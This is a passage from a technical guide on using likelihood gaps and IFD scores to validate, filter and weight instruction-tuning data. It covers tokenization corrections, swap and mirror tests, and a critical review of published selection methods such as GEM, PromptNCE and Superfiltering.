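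### The first token

If the empty-prompt pass has no start-of-text marker, the model has no context for predicting the first token of the response, and standard code may drop that token without warning. The conditional sum then has one more term than the empty-prompt sum. In the "It's Buenos Aires" example, dropping "It's" from the empty-prompt pass would lower the total gap from 12.1 to 7.5 nats. A one-token response would have no empty-prompt score.

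Even with a marker, the first token has almost no context, so it will often have one of the largest gaps in the response.

A leading space makes this worse. Suppose all tokens that begin with a space have a combined probability of 0.001 at the start of a document. If every response begins with such a token, the space alone lowers each response's log-likelihood by 6.9 nats in the empty-prompt pass. This doesn't change the ranking by total gap, but it raises the per-token gap by 1.4 nats for a five-token response and only 0.03 for a 200-token response.

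Pimentel and Meister (2024), in *How to Compute the Probability of a Word*, derive corrections for problems of this kind. Here, the correction is to condition on the response beginning with a space:

corrected p(y₁) = p(y₁) / Σ p(s)

The sum covers every token s that begins with a space. The model's prediction for the first position already contains these probabilities, so the correction needs no extra run. The conditional pass should use the same division, and its sum will often be close to 1.

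### The end-of-response token

Leading spaces also shift the probability that a word has ended into the next token's score. *Leading Whitespaces of Language Models' Subword Vocabulary Pose a Confound* (Oh and Schuler, 2024) compares "I was a matron in France" with "I was a mat in France". GPT-2 splits "matron" into " mat" and "ron", so " mat" must be at least as probable as "matron", although the second sentence is much odder. The penalty for ending the word at "mat" falls on the next token, " in". This hardly affects the total for a whole response, but it can mislead a curator who selects or weights individual tokens.

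No token after the last word accounts for the probability that the word ends there, unless the score includes the end-of-response marker. Without the marker, the score for "mat" is the probability that a response begins with those letters, so it also counts responses that begin with "matron" or "mattress". The score for "Yes" likewise includes every longer answer that begins with "Yes".

The end-of-response marker can also carry information about how well the response fits the prompt. After "Is 17 prime? Answer in one word", a model might end the response after "Yes" with probability 0.95, compared with 0.05 after a blank message. The marker then adds 2.9 nats to the gap. After "Explain why 17 is prime", the probability might be 0.005, and the marker then subtracts 2.3 nats.

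In general, if a response has N tokens and a per-token gap of g, then adding one token with a gap of d changes the average by

(d − g) / (N + 1)

The table shows the change in nats per token when the average starts at 1.0.

| Tokens before the addition | Added token has a gap of 5 nats | Added token has a gap of 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.00 | −0.50 |
| 5 | +0.67 | −0.17 |
| 20 | +0.19 | −0.05 |
| 200 | +0.02 | −0.005 |

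For one-word answers, counting the end-of-reply marker can affect the score more than anything else about the response. It makes sense to count it when the response is complete, using whichever marker the model learned to produce.

A response cut short has no real ending, so its score should leave out the end marker. The position of the cut also matters. Xu and colleagues found that, after "natural language", Llama 3.2 gave " processing" a probability of 0.788 but " processin" only 0.0000135, a difference of about 11 nats in log probability. Cutting responses at a fixed number of characters can produce fragments like this, so it is safer to cut them between tokens.

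### Summing over tokenizations

Strictly, the probability of a string is the sum of the probabilities of every token sequence that spells it:

p(string) = Σ p(t), over all token sequences t that decode to the string

Even "Hello, world" can be tokenized in 78 ways with GPT-2's vocabulary, according to Vieira and colleagues. Scoring only the canonical tokenization therefore underestimates the string's probability. Cao and Rimell call the sum over all tokenizations the marginal likelihood, which is unrelated to averaging over prompts.

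The number of possible tokenizations grows exponentially with the length of the text, so researchers estimate the sum over them from a sample. Cao and Rimell drew 128 tokenizations of each document and weighted them to correct for how likely each was to be drawn. With their own models, trained on news, summing over tokenizations lowered perplexity per word by about 0.3% on held-out English news and up to 1.9% on scientific abstracts. A 1.9% reduction is about 0.019 nats per word, or 1.9 nats over 100 words.

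In *Should you marginalize over possible tokenizations?* (2023), Chirkova, Kruszewski and colleagues extended the test to GPT-2 and the multilingual model BLOOM. The neglected part was usually less than 0.5% of the log-likelihood. With BLOOM, it was 0.1% for French, 0.6% for Python, 1.0% for Urdu and C++, and 1.3% for Basque. The highest figure was 2.0%, for GPT-2 on transcribed speeches. For a 200-token response with a loss of 2 nats per token, 0.5% is 2 nats and 2% is 8 nats.

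Most of this error should cancel, because both likelihoods leave out the alternative splits. In Wikipedia text, Chirkova and colleagues found that the default split had a probability above 0.999 for 90% of words and below 0.5 for only 0.7%, mostly rare words such as "temnospondyls". If such a word appears in the prompt, the model may give nearly all of the word's probability to the split used there. Without the prompt, the default split might get only half, which would make the gap 0.7 nats too high.

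Vieira and colleagues report a much larger effect on text from WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. For four models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, approximately summing over tokenizations lowered the average loss by 16% to 19% compared with using only the canonical one. For Llama 3.2 1B, the difference was 0.12 bits per byte, or about 70 nats over 800 bytes. They attribute the effect partly to text whose most likely tokenization is not the canonical one. But they tested only the first 4,000 bytes of the collection, which has unusual spacing around punctuation, and their estimates have wide confidence intervals. The earlier studies covered far more text and are probably a better guide to ordinary responses.

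The full sum is therefore rarely worth computing for data selection. Chirkova and colleagues recommend their method only for analysis, because it samples 30 tokenizations and processes each text word by word. A curator whose data includes a lot of technical vocabulary, code or text in a less common language could try it on a few hundred pairs and check whether the ranking changes. *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (2026) reports that the effect of an unusual split also depends on the language, so a check on English pairs would not show whether the ranking changes for Urdu.

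### Comparing models with different tokenizers

Two models' per-token gaps are not directly comparable if their tokenizers differ. A cutoff of 0.2 nats per token is 0.05 nats per byte if tokens average four bytes, and 0.067 if they average three. Total gaps and gaps per byte avoid this problem, except for the error from neglecting other tokenizations of the same text. They still depend on what each model has learned.

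Some methods remove the remaining dependence on tokenization by converting the model. *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (Hayase, Liu and colleagues, 2025) turns a model that uses byte-pair encoding into one that predicts bytes, which also solves the boundary problem. When Xu and colleagues applied this method to Qwen3-32B, its accuracy on their repetition test rose from 5–16% to 100% in Chinese, German and code. *Transducing Language Models* (2026) generalizes such conversions to other units, including words. A curator who needs one score per response usually needs only a clean boundary and a byte count.

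Token-level scores must be converted if the scoring model and the model in training split the text differently. *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy* (2026) transfers log-probabilities between tokenizers in proportion to the characters their tokens share. Suppose the scoring model splits "unhappiness" into "unhappy" and "ness", as in the paper's simplified example, and the other model splits it into "un" and "happiness". If the gap is 3.5 nats for "unhappy" and 0.2 for "ness", then "un" gets two sevenths of the first gap, or 1.0 nats, and "happiness" gets the other 2.5 nats plus the 0.2 from "ness". The shares must be added, not averaged, so that the total stays at 3.7 nats however finely either tokenizer splits the word.

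## Testing whether the score tracks the match between prompt and response

Before using a score, a curator can build pairs whose correct ranking is known and check the score against them. A few hundred pairs are usually enough.

### Shuffled pairs

The basic test pairs each response with a prompt from another example and counts how often the original pair scores higher. A score unrelated to the match would average 50%. With 500 comparisons, a result of 95% has a margin of error of about two points. Even a score that measures the match perfectly may fall short of 100%, because some responses also happen to fit the new prompt.

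If only the prompt changes, log p(y) is the same in both scores and cancels. The check then tests only the conditional likelihood, so a score can pass even with a very poor stand-in for the marginal. The response's length also cancels, so the total gap, the per-token gap and both versions of IFD all get the same result. To test the rest of the score, the curator must also keep the prompt fixed and swap the response.

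An invented example shows the difference. The table gives log-likelihoods for two responses.

| Response | After "17 is a prime number, isn't it?" | After a request for a lentil recipe | After a blank message |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes, that's right" | −0.1 | −9 | −5 |
| A 100-token lentil recipe | −120 | −80 | −130 |

Both responses are more likely after their own prompts, so the score passes the test when only the prompt changes. But after the question about 17, the recipe has a total gap of 10 nats and the correct reply has a gap of 4.9. A 5-nat threshold would keep the mismatched recipe and drop the correct reply. The per-token gap ranks the two correctly, at 0.1 for the recipe and about 1 for the reply.

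The error comes from the blank message, which makes the recipe less likely than even an unrelated prompt does. Shuffled pairs can reveal this error. With the true marginal likelihood, p(y|x)/p(y) averages 1 over all prompts in the pool for any response, so the average log ratio cannot be above zero. If the average log ratio computed with the blank message is positive for shuffled pairs, the blank message is giving responses too low a likelihood.

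A stricter version also tests the size of the gaps. Place the true response among K − 1 others drawn at random from the pool. As Woodrow and Piech show, restating an earlier derivation, the probability that candidate i is the true one is

exp(PMIᵢ) / [ exp(PMI₁) + … + exp(PMI_K) ]

The curator can test this formula by using it to turn each gap into a probability, then checking how often the candidates are the true responses. About 90% of the candidates given a probability of 90% should be true responses. In the example, the formula gives the recipe a 99.4% probability of being the true response to the question about 17.

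Even if a score identifies shuffled pairs accurately, filtering with it can remove more good pairs than mismatched ones when mismatches are rare. Suppose 1% of 10,000 pairs are mismatched, and a cutoff catches 95% of those but also removes 5% of the good pairs. The filter then removes 95 mismatched pairs and 495 good ones.

### A published swap test

*Benchmarking LLMs' Judgments with No Gold Standard* (Xu, Schoenebeck and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar test on restaurant reviews. Its method, GEM, scores a review by how much it raises the likelihood of another review of the same restaurant. GEM was designed for academic peer review, where there is no correct answer to compare with.

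GEM first uses GPT-4o to rewrite the reviews in a uniform style. Each peer review becomes a list of short lines, such as "The reviewer appreciates the well-written paper", that omit details of the paper's content. Llama-3.1 8B then computes the likelihood of one reviewer's list given the other's. The second likelihood is computed with "Not Available" in place of the other reviewer's list.

The researchers took 300 restaurants from Yelp and replaced one review of each with a review of a different restaurant. The average score fell by 0.52 standard deviations. If the scores of true and swapped pairs follow bell curves of equal width, a random true pair outscores a random swapped pair about 64% of the time. BERTScore, which compares numerical representations of the words in two texts, fell by 0.72 standard deviations, so under the same assumption it would score the true pair higher about 70%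 of the time.

GEM detected the swaps on average but would be a poor filter for individual pairs, and a method that uses no likelihoods did better. Reviews of different restaurants have much in common, especially after rewriting. Swaps should be easier to detect in most instruction data, since a recipe and a proof, for example, share very little.

### Prompts from the same topic

Randomly shuffling the prompts is an easy test because the wrong prompt is usually about a different topic, so a score that only measured whether the topics match would pass. A harder test swaps prompts within a topic, using the dataset's own topic labels or an automatic grouping of similar prompts.

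The response "It's Buenos Aires" should score higher after "What is the capital of Argentina?" than after "What is the capital of Chile?" It need not score higher than it does after "What is the largest city in Argentina?", because it answers that question too. The curator should therefore read a sample of the failures to see whether the response also fits the other prompt before concluding that the score is faulty.

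Xu and colleagues also tested a version called GEM-S, which supplies background information in both runs so the gap measures only what the review adds. When the background was the restaurant's category, the drop after swapping reviews shrank from 0.52 to 0.28 standard deviations. Much of what GEM had detected was probably the type of restaurant.

Their scores for reviews written by language models show a similar effect. With Llama-3.1 70B as the scoring model, reviews by Claude 3 Opus had an average gap of 25.8. Supplying the paper's abstract in both runs lowered this to 11.5, and adding a summary of the strengths and weaknesses that the paper itself states lowered it to 5.9. Several large models ranked above human reviewers on the first two measures, but the humans ranked first on the third.

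A curator can copy this design by naming the topic in the stand-in, for example "a question about South American cities". If most of the gap disappears, the score mainly measures topic.

A response can be on topic but make little sense and still have a large gap, as Holtzman and colleagues' HellaSwag result suggested. Neither kind of swap tests for such responses.

### Padding, paraphrases, generic replies and copied prompts

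Another set of checks alters the response in ways that have a predictable effect on relatedness.

Padding a response should change its score little. Appending "I hope this helps! Let me know if you have any other questions" to "It's Buenos Aires" might add 15 tokens that are equally likely with and without the prompt. The total gap stays at 12.1 nats, but the per-token gap falls from 4.0 to 0.67, and the perplexity version of IFD rises from 0.02 to 0.51.

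The curator can check how precise the score is by having a model write several paraphrases of each response and comparing the spread of their gaps with the spread across the dataset. If rewording a response typically moves its gap by 5 nats, a difference of 3 nats between two pairs could come from wording alone.

A generic reply, such as "That depends on several factors", should score near zero after most prompts. If its score is large and positive after every prompt, the problem is again the stand-in.

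For the copying check, the curator replaces the response with the text of the prompt. The gap will usually rise towards its limit, as explained earlier. If "What is the capital of Argentina?" has a log-likelihood of −25 by itself and −2 after the same words, its gap is 23 nats, nearly twice that of the correct answer. No choice of stand-in fixes this, but a separate filter for long word sequences shared with the prompt can catch such responses. The filter must exempt tasks such as proofreading, where a good response repeats most of the text.

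### GEM's tests against rephrasing and lengthening

Xu and colleagues altered human reviews of 300 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine learning conference. Three of the alterations remove information and should lower the score, while the other three keep the meaning and should not raise it. The table gives the change in average score, in standard deviations, for GEM with two different rewriting models and for GPT-4o asked to grade the reviews directly.

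| Change to the review | GEM, rewriting by GPT-4o | GEM, rewriting by Llama 3.2 90B | GPT-4o as grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete every other sentence | −0.40 | −0.57 | −1.29 |
| Delete them and fill the gaps with uninformative sentences | −0.31 | −0.32 | −0.42 |
| Substitute a review written from the abstract alone | −0.19 | −0.08 | +0.72 |
| Rephrase with GPT-4o | −0.06 | −0.13 | +0.19 |
| Rephrase with Llama 3.1 | −0.11 | +0.12 | +0.10 |
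| Add stock introductions to each section | −0.06 | +0.14 | +0.11 |

When GPT-4o does the rewriting, GEM passes every test. The direct grader is more sensitive to missing sentences, but it gives higher scores to padded reviews and to a review made up by a model that had seen only the abstract.

GEM's resistance to padding depends on the rewriting step, however. When Llama did the rewriting, padding and one kind of rephrasing raised the score, probably because Llama removes less of the padding than GPT-4o does before scoring. A curator who scores responses without rewriting them doesn't have this protection. The paper also tests a version without rewriting, but it reports the same three numbers for the harmful changes and the harmless ones. At least one set is probably a copying error, so we can't tell from these figures how the plain gap behaves.

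GEM also alters the text that the model reads first and keeps the scored text the same, which is like padding the prompt in instruction data. Its results are therefore weak evidence about the effect of padding the response, which changes both likelihoods and the token count.

GEM's scores also agree moderately well with human judgment. An instructor graded about 180 student reviews of project proposals as A, B or C. The rank correlation with these grades was 0.43 for GEM (0.30 without rewriting), 0.48 for GEM-S with an abstract as background, and 0.54 for GPT-4o as a grader.

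The paper proves that a more informative set of reviews gets at least as high an average score, apart from a small error, if the model's probabilities are close enough to the true ones. The proof covers averages over a very large dataset, not single pairs. One experiment shows that training the scoring model on the right kind of text doesn't always help. Xu and colleagues trained the 8-billion-parameter model on reviews of 1,000 other papers to improve its estimates, but GEM became less sensitive. Its score dropped by 0.16 standard deviations instead of 0.40 when every other sentence was missing, and didn't drop significantly for reviews based on the abstract alone.

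### Comparison with PMI from human answers

Shuffled pairs show whether a score ranks a true pair above a false one, but not whether it gives the right value. To check the value, a curator needs pairs with a known PMI. Woodrow and Piech took 500 such pairs from each of the three datasets of human answers mentioned earlier: word associations, emotion labels for Reddit comments (three to five raters per comment), and sentence pairs. For each sentence pair, 100 people judged whether one sentence follows from the other, contradicts it or does neither.

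Their estimates come from asking a model to state probabilities in words, which also works with hosted models that don't provide token probabilities. A model asked for the probability of a single answer has nothing to compare it with. If the model is asked to divide 100% among five listed answers, it assigns them too much, because no share is set aside for the thousands of unlisted ones. The main method, PromptNCE, adds an "OTHER" option for the remainder. The researchers separately ask the model how common the answer is in general, giving it a few examples from the dataset as a guide.

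The table gives results for Claude Sonnet 4. All correlations are rank correlations with the true PMI.

| | Word associations | Emotions | Sentence pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible answers | 10,469 | 28 | 3 |
| Variance of log p(y) divided by variance of log p(y\|x) | 3.86 | 2.69 | 0.07 |
| Correlation using true answer frequency alone | 0.86 | 0.77 | −0.03 |
| Best correlation from the model's own estimates | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.78 |
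| PromptNCE with estimated p(y) | 0.70 | 0.57 | 0.78 |
| PromptNCE with true p(y) | 0.88 | 0.65 | Almost unchanged |

For word associations and emotions, ranking answers by rarity alone, without using the prompt, predicts PMI better than any of the model's full estimates. A high correlation with PMI is therefore weak evidence that a score tracks the match between prompt and response, unless the score clearly beats the rarity ranking. On word associations, PromptNCE reaches a correlation of 0.88 when given the true p(y), only slightly above the 0.86 from rarity alone.

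When the researchers used the probabilities for five listed answers without an estimate of p(y), the correlation was 0.22 for word associations and 0.13 for emotions. Subtracting the estimated log p(y) raised these to 0.71 and 0.52. For the sentence pairs, the correlation was 0.78 with or without this subtraction.

Estimates of p(y|x) show more directly whether a model captures the match between prompt and response. PromptNCE's estimates correlated with the human answers at 0.45, 0.27 and 0.80 on the three datasets. Token probabilities from Llama-3.1 70B did nearly as well on the first two but much worse on the sentence pairs. The correlations for emotions may be low partly because there were only five raters, so the share of raters giving a particular answer can take only six values.

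Repeating the question doesn't help much, because a score can be very stable and still be wrong. The researchers asked GPT-5.2 about 50 word pairs ten times. Any two runs correlated at 0.86 on average, but each run correlated at only about 0.43 with the human answers. Averaging all ten runs gave a correlation of 0.44 with the human answers.

### When a likelihood score preferred the generic text

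Woodrow and Piech's test with summaries of programming students had no true PMI to check against. A teacher read four consecutive versions of code by each of 100 students in an online course and wrote a short summary of each student. A good score should be higher when a student's code is paired with the teacher's summary of that student than when it is paired with a generic summary.

PromptNCE did so in 88.0% of comparisons when the code came from the period the teacher had seen, and in 73.5% when the code was from later. GEM with the 8-billion-parameter Llama model did so in only 27.3% of comparisons on the earlier code and 18.4% on the later code. Chance is 50% and the standard errors are about 3 percentage points, so GEM consistently favored the generic summary.

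The marginal likelihood can't explain the failure, because both summaries precede the same program and log p(y) cancels. The model must have assigned the student's code a higher probability after the generic summary. Woodrow and Piech don't explain why. The two kinds of summary may differ in length and style as well as content, and any of these could affect the code's probability. Comparing the teacher's summary of one student with the same teacher's summary of another would separate content from style.

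Xu and colleagues got useful results from a model of the same size, so size alone doesn't account for the difference. In their main tests, the model predicted one list of short judgments from another in the same format. In the programming test, it had to predict a beginner's code from a prose description. Instruction data often involve a similar change, from a request to an essay or a program, so the programming result seems the more relevant warning. But it comes from one course, and the researchers call it a proof of concept. GEM's better results are also shifts in averages, which can be statistically clear even when many individual comparisons show the opposite.

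A score validated on one kind of text may not work on another. Running the shuffled-pair check separately for code, essays, short answers and each language would reveal a failure like this one, which an overall average could hide.

### The mirror image

Because PMI is symmetric, a coherent joint distribution must satisfy

log p(y|x) − log p(y) = log p(x|y) − log p(x)

To compute the right-hand side, the model scores the prompt twice, first with the response placed before it (for example, "Answer:" followed by "Question:") and then without the response.

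*A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (2021) proves that a model's estimate of mutual information is symmetric for every possible dataset exactly when its probabilities are consistent with each other. Language models aren't guaranteed to have consistent probabilities. *Probability Consistency in Large Language Models* (2025) notes that all orders of prediction give the same probability in theory, but a model trained to predict forwards doesn't explicitly learn the backward probabilities. Lei and colleagues' results, described earlier, show how much the two directions can differ on question-answer data.

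In *CONTESTS*, Wagner, Slavutsky and Abend (2024) tested consistency on pairs of neighbouring words. They hid both words, had a model predict one and then the other, and repeated this in the opposite order. Multiplying the two probabilities should give the same result in either order. Every model failed this test, including on news published after its training data ended. Models that predict text from left to right had larger discrepancies than models trained to fill in blanks, and the discrepancies grew with model size, so a larger scoring model may not be more consistent. However, the left-to-right models had to follow an instruction to fill in the blanks, which is not their usual task, and two adjacent words are very different from a prompt and a full response.

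Holtzman and colleagues' reversed COPA questions provide another mirror test. For the largest GPT-3 model, PMI's accuracy was 89.2% in the original direction and 83.6% in reverse. For the smallest GPT-2 model, it was 62.8% and 63.2%. Holtzman and colleagues expected some difference because "so" and "because" are not perfect opposites. Even similar accuracies don't prove symmetry, since the model may get different questions right in each direction.

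Xu and colleagues computed p(x) p(y|x) and p(y) p(x|y) for 5,328 pairs of reviews and found a rank correlation of 0.943 between them. This result is more encouraging, but these are joint probabilities, which vary enormously with the length and wording of both texts. The gap is what remains after subtracting log p(x) and log p(y) from the log joint probability, and it varies much less.

Suppose the true joint log-probabilities have a spread of 100 nats, and each direction adds an independent error of 25 nats. The joint log-probabilities from the two directions then have a correlation of 0.94. If the true gaps have a spread of 20 nats, the same errors leave a correlation of 0.39 between the gaps from the two directions. A curator should therefore compare the gaps rather than the joint log-probabilities.

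A model that ignored its context would pass the mirror check perfectly, with a gap of zero in both directions, so passing doesn't show that the score tracks the match between prompt and response. Failing shows that at least one direction is wrong, but not which one. The pairs whose two gaps differ most are worth reading, since they may include memorized text, copied prompts or very short prompts with long responses.

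Another option is to combine the two directions. *Linguistic Dependencies and Statistical Dependence* (2021), which uses PMI to link words within sentences, adds the two scores. Using just one direction, or the larger of the two scores, gave very similar overall results. That may not hold for prompts and responses, which differ much more in length and form than two words do.

### Comparing scores across prompts

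Filtering a dataset with a single cutoff requires scores that are comparable across prompts, not just scores that rank the responses to one prompt. A gap of 10 nats must mean roughly the same thing for every prompt, or the cutoff will be stricter for some prompts than for others.

Cheng, Lin and Yang (2026), in *Score × Decoder*, tested this property for several scores, including a contrastive one that resembles the gap. Unlike in contrastive decoding, both likelihoods come from the same model, and both runs include the question. The difference is that one run also includes reasoning. For the chat version of Qwen3-1.7B, this is the model's own thinking before it answers. For the base version, it is a written analysis of the problem. The score is

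log p(answer | question, reasoning) − log p(answer | question)

The experiment uses 100 answers to each of 500 mathematics problems to test whether this score identifies correct answers. It therefore doesn't measure how well an answer fits its question.

The researchers pooled all the answers and correlated each score with correctness. The contrastive score had a rank correlation of 0.04 for the base model and −0.32 for the chat model, so the chat model's higher-scoring answers were less likely to be correct. The researchers also asked each model whether its answer was right and used the probability it assigned to "correct" as a score. This score had a correlation of about 0.5 for both models.

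Cheng and colleagues explain that the size of the contrastive score depends on how much the reasoning changes the likelihoods, which varies from problem to problem. Easy problems may account for much of the negative correlation. A chat model can answer them without the extra reasoning, so correct answers to these problems would have small gaps. When the researchers left out problems that the model solved at least 90% of the time, the correlation weakened from −0.32 to −0.09.

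The contrastive score was also the worst at ranking answers to the same problem, so it would have done badly even with a separate cutoff for each problem. Poor comparability across problems is therefore only part of the explanation. The study covers one small model family and one type of task.

The difference in log-likelihood with and without the prompt could have a similar weakness, because some prompts supply far more information than others. A detailed brief can raise the log-likelihood of its response by hundreds of nats, while "Tell me a joke" can't. To measure the effect, a curator can score several mismatched responses after each prompt and calculate two rates. The first is how often the true response beats a mismatched one after the same prompt, and the second is how often a true pair beats a mismatched pair from anywhere in the dataset. If the first is 98% and the second is 80%,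 the score ranks responses to the same prompt well but isn't reliable enough for a single cutoff across the dataset.

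## Turning the score into a filter or weight for instruction data

After scoring every pair, a curator still has to decide which end of the ranking to keep. Published methods differ on this, and the choice matters more than most details of the formula.

### Which end to keep

If the score measures relatedness, the natural policy is to keep the pairs in which the prompt most raises the likelihood of the response, as Kadasi and colleagues do. When a prompt makes a response far more likely, the two almost certainly belong together.

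IFD selection instead favors examples where the prompt helps only a little. It discards scores above 1 as probable mismatches and keeps the highest of the rest. The reasoning is that a model gets most of its knowledge before instruction tuning and mainly needs to learn to follow instructions. If the prompt already makes the response easy to predict, the model can follow that instruction and has little to gain from the example.

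The table gives the perplexity version of IFD for some pairs from earlier examples.

| Prompt | Response | IFD | Good pair? |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the capital of Argentina? | "It's Buenos Aires" | 0.02 | Yes |
| What is the capital of Argentina? | The question, repeated | 0.04 | No |
| 17 is a prime number, isn't it? | "Yes, that's right" | 0.38 | Yes |
| 17 is a prime number, isn't it? | A lentil recipe | 0.90 | No |
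| Print the MIT License | The licence text | 0.96 | Yes, but the model already knows it |

A filter that keeps the lowest-scoring examples selects the copied question along with the correct answer. Keeping the highest-scoring examples instead selects the recipe and the licence, and drops both short correct answers.

Neither policy directly measures how much the model has left to learn, which depends on the loss with the prompt. Suppose the prompt lowers one response's loss from 2.1 to 0.1 nats per token and another's from 5 to 3. Both have a perplexity ratio of 0.14, but with the prompt the model predicts the first very well and the second still badly. The loss version of IFD separates them, at 0.05 and 0.60. A curator can also record the gap and the loss with the prompt separately, using the gap to check relatedness and the loss to judge what remains to be learned.

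IFD is easy to read backwards. In *Towards Automatic Continual Learning*, Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2025) filter medical data by keeping scores between a chosen minimum and 1. They describe a high score as a sign that the instruction strongly influences the response, but under their formula it indicates a weak influence. The filter may still work, because they keep retraining the small scoring model on the same data as the deployed model. Once the scoring model has learned some material, its loss with the prompt should fall, taking the IFD below the minimum so that the filter removes that material.

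Other papers use IFD to compare versions of the same data. In *Selective Reflection-Tuning* (2024), a teacher model rewrites each pair, and the method keeps the version with the higher IFD for the student. Used alone, this rule would favour a rewrite that lost useful details from the instruction, because the prompt would then help less in predicting the response. *Instruction Quality Matters* (2026) reports that improving a set of instructions raised the mean IFD from 0.642 to 0.682, and takes this as evidence that the tasks did not become easier. The rise could also mean that the new prompts are less predictive of the responses.

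Another option is to drop the examples at both extremes of the score. *InstructDiff* (2026) does this with a related score, the difference between two losses, on the grounds that one extreme contains redundant examples and the other incomprehensible ones.

### The original IFD experiments

Li and colleagues introduced IFD in 2023 with a three-stage procedure. They first grouped the instructions in a dataset into 100 clusters, took ten examples from each, and trained LLaMA-7B on these 1,000 examples for a single pass to give the base model some practice in treating a prompt as an instruction. They then scored the whole dataset with this model. Finally, they trained a model on the pairs with the highest scores below 1.

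On Alpaca, a dataset of 52,002 examples written by an OpenAI model, the filter kept about 5%. Three people compared the resulting model with one trained on all of Alpaca, using 100 instructions and majority votes. The model trained on the selection won 49 comparisons, tied 25 and lost 26. If the two models were equally good, a split this uneven among the 75 decided comparisons would happen about 1% of the time. On WizardLM, a dataset of more complex instructions, the model trained on a 10% selection won 37, tied 32 and lost 31, a difference that could easily be chance.

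Benchmark results were mixed. The Alpaca selection raised the score on AlpacaEval, where GPT-4 compares responses with those of an older model, from 26.5% to 34.7%. It also raised accuracy on ARC's science questions from 42.7% to 53.9%. But accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, fell from 41.7% to 36.5%.

The researchers also trained models on other small subsets of Alpaca. Random subsets of 5%, 10% and 15% did worse than the full dataset, and so did subsets chosen only for variety. Subsets of responses with a high loss given the prompt did much worse. The pairs with the lowest IFD produced the worst models.

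That last result is strong evidence against keeping only the pairs where the prompt helps most. It is less informative about using the gap to remove mismatched pairs, because that filter keeps most of the dataset rather than just one extreme.

The brief first training helped, but a 10% selection beat the full dataset even without it. Using 100 examples for this training made little difference, 300 gave a clear improvement, and larger numbers added nothing more. For Llama 2, the researchers skipped this stage and put the data in a chat prompt format instead. A 5% selection then raised the 7-billion-parameter model's AlpacaEval score from 27.8% to 36.8%.

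### Difficulty, open-endedness or length

To see what IFD selects, Li and colleagues extracted the main verb and its object from each Alpaca instruction. Among the 5% of pairs with the highest scores, 261 instructions asked the model to write, generate or create a story, 94 asked for a list, and 48 asked it to explain a concept. Among the 5% with the lowest scores, the most common requests were to rewrite a sentence (155 instructions) and to edit one (89).

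They conclude that IFD finds instructions that need creativity and deep understanding. But two simpler properties could produce the same pattern.

The score depends partly on how open-ended the task is. A request for a story about a dragon has many good responses, so the prompt does little to help the model predict the exact words of any one of them. An edited sentence repeats most of the original, which is in the prompt, so nearly every word is predictable. The score also depends on the response's length. If a 400-token story and a 12-token edit both have a total gap of 24 nats, their per-token gaps are 0.06 and 2.0, and their perplexity ratios are 0.94 and 0.14.

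Averaged over pairs from the true distribution, the total gap breaks down as follows:

mean total gap = mutual information − excess loss with the prompt + excess loss without it

Here the excess loss is how many nats worse the model does than the best possible predictor. Only the excess loss with the prompt is difficulty as Li and colleagues mean it. If the mutual information is small, IFD can be high even when the model uses the prompt perfectly.

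A curator can partly separate these explanations by scoring the pairs again with a much stronger model. If the gap grows, the first model probably failed to use the prompt; if it stays small, the request is probably open-ended. Ranking pairs within length bands shows how much of the selection depends on length.

*"High-Quality" Data for Early-Stage Instruction Tuning* (Necula, Gvadzabia and Serrano, 2026) provides some independent evidence for the length explanation. Necula and colleagues sorted instruction data by several simple measures, split each ranking into three groups with about the same number of tokens, and trained a model on each group. The best predictor of a group's value was the response ratio, the share of an example taken up by the response. Story requests have a high response ratio because their prompts are short and their responses long. Selecting the 5% of examples with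 the highest IFD may therefore select far more than 5% of the response tokens, so comparing selections with equal numbers of tokens is fairer.

High IFD also doesn't reliably identify examples that help with other tasks. *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* measures how much a pair lowers the IFD of related prompts when the model reads it first as a worked example. The top 10% by this measure and the top 10% by IFD shared 10.1% of their examples on Alpaca-GPT-4 and 14.4% on WizardLM, compared with 10% expected by chance. Over the full rankings, the correlations were 0.39 and 0.26. These are modest but positive, although the paper's abstract calls the relationship negative.

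### Superfiltering

Scoring a large dataset with the model being trained can take longer than the training itself. *Superfiltering* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) therefore scored the data with GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters, and used the selected examples to train Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. It skipped the brief first training and kept the examples with the highest scores below 1.

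Their case rests on the two models ranking the data similarly. The table compares the IFD rankings from GPT-2 and Llama 2 7B.

| Dataset | Rank correlation | Shared examples in the top 5% | Shared examples in the top 15% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 0.68 | 28% | 49% |
| Alpaca-GPT-4 | 0.79 | 24% | 51% |
| WizardLM | 0.80 | 42% | 61% |

The overlap is well above chance, but most of the examples selected at the 5% level differ. A higher correlation over the whole ranking doesn't guarantee more overlap at the top. On Alpaca-GPT-4, the larger GPT-2 XL had a correlation of 0.82 with Llama 2 but shared only 18% of the top 5%.

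GPT-2 took 8 minutes to score Alpaca, while Llama 2 7B took 161. When people compared a model trained on the 5% of the data selected using GPT-2 with one trained on the full dataset, the 5% model won 50 times, tied 18 and lost 32. On Alpaca-GPT-4, which has better responses, the 5% model won 49 times, tied 5 and lost 46.

GPT-2 saved time but selected less effective training data than Llama 2 7B. The researchers had GPT-4 judge the trained models' responses and computed a winning score, defined as 1 plus wins minus losses divided by total comparisons. Against a model trained on all of Alpaca, a model trained on 5% of it scored 1.13 when GPT-2 selected the data and 1.30 when Llama 2 7B did. Llama 2's selections also won the direct comparisons at 5%, 10% and 15%. The researchers attribute this to the match between the scoring model and the model being trained.

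They interpret the agreement between small and large models as a sign that some instructions are difficult for every model. Both models may instead be responding to length and open-endedness, which don't depend on the model doing the scoring. It seems odd that nearly the same instructions would be hard for a model with 124 million parameters and one with 7 billion. The advantage of scoring with Llama 2 suggests that IFD also contains some information specific to the scoring model, but probably less than its name implies.

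### Scoring only the tokens the prompt affects

*T-SHIRT* addresses a flaw in selecting the pairs with the highest IFD scores below 1. If the prompt raised the log-probability of every response token by just 0.01 nats, the IFD would be 0.99 and the pair would rank near the top, even though no part of the response depended much on the prompt. The method therefore computes the perplexity ratio only on the tokens whose log-probabilities the prompt changes most.

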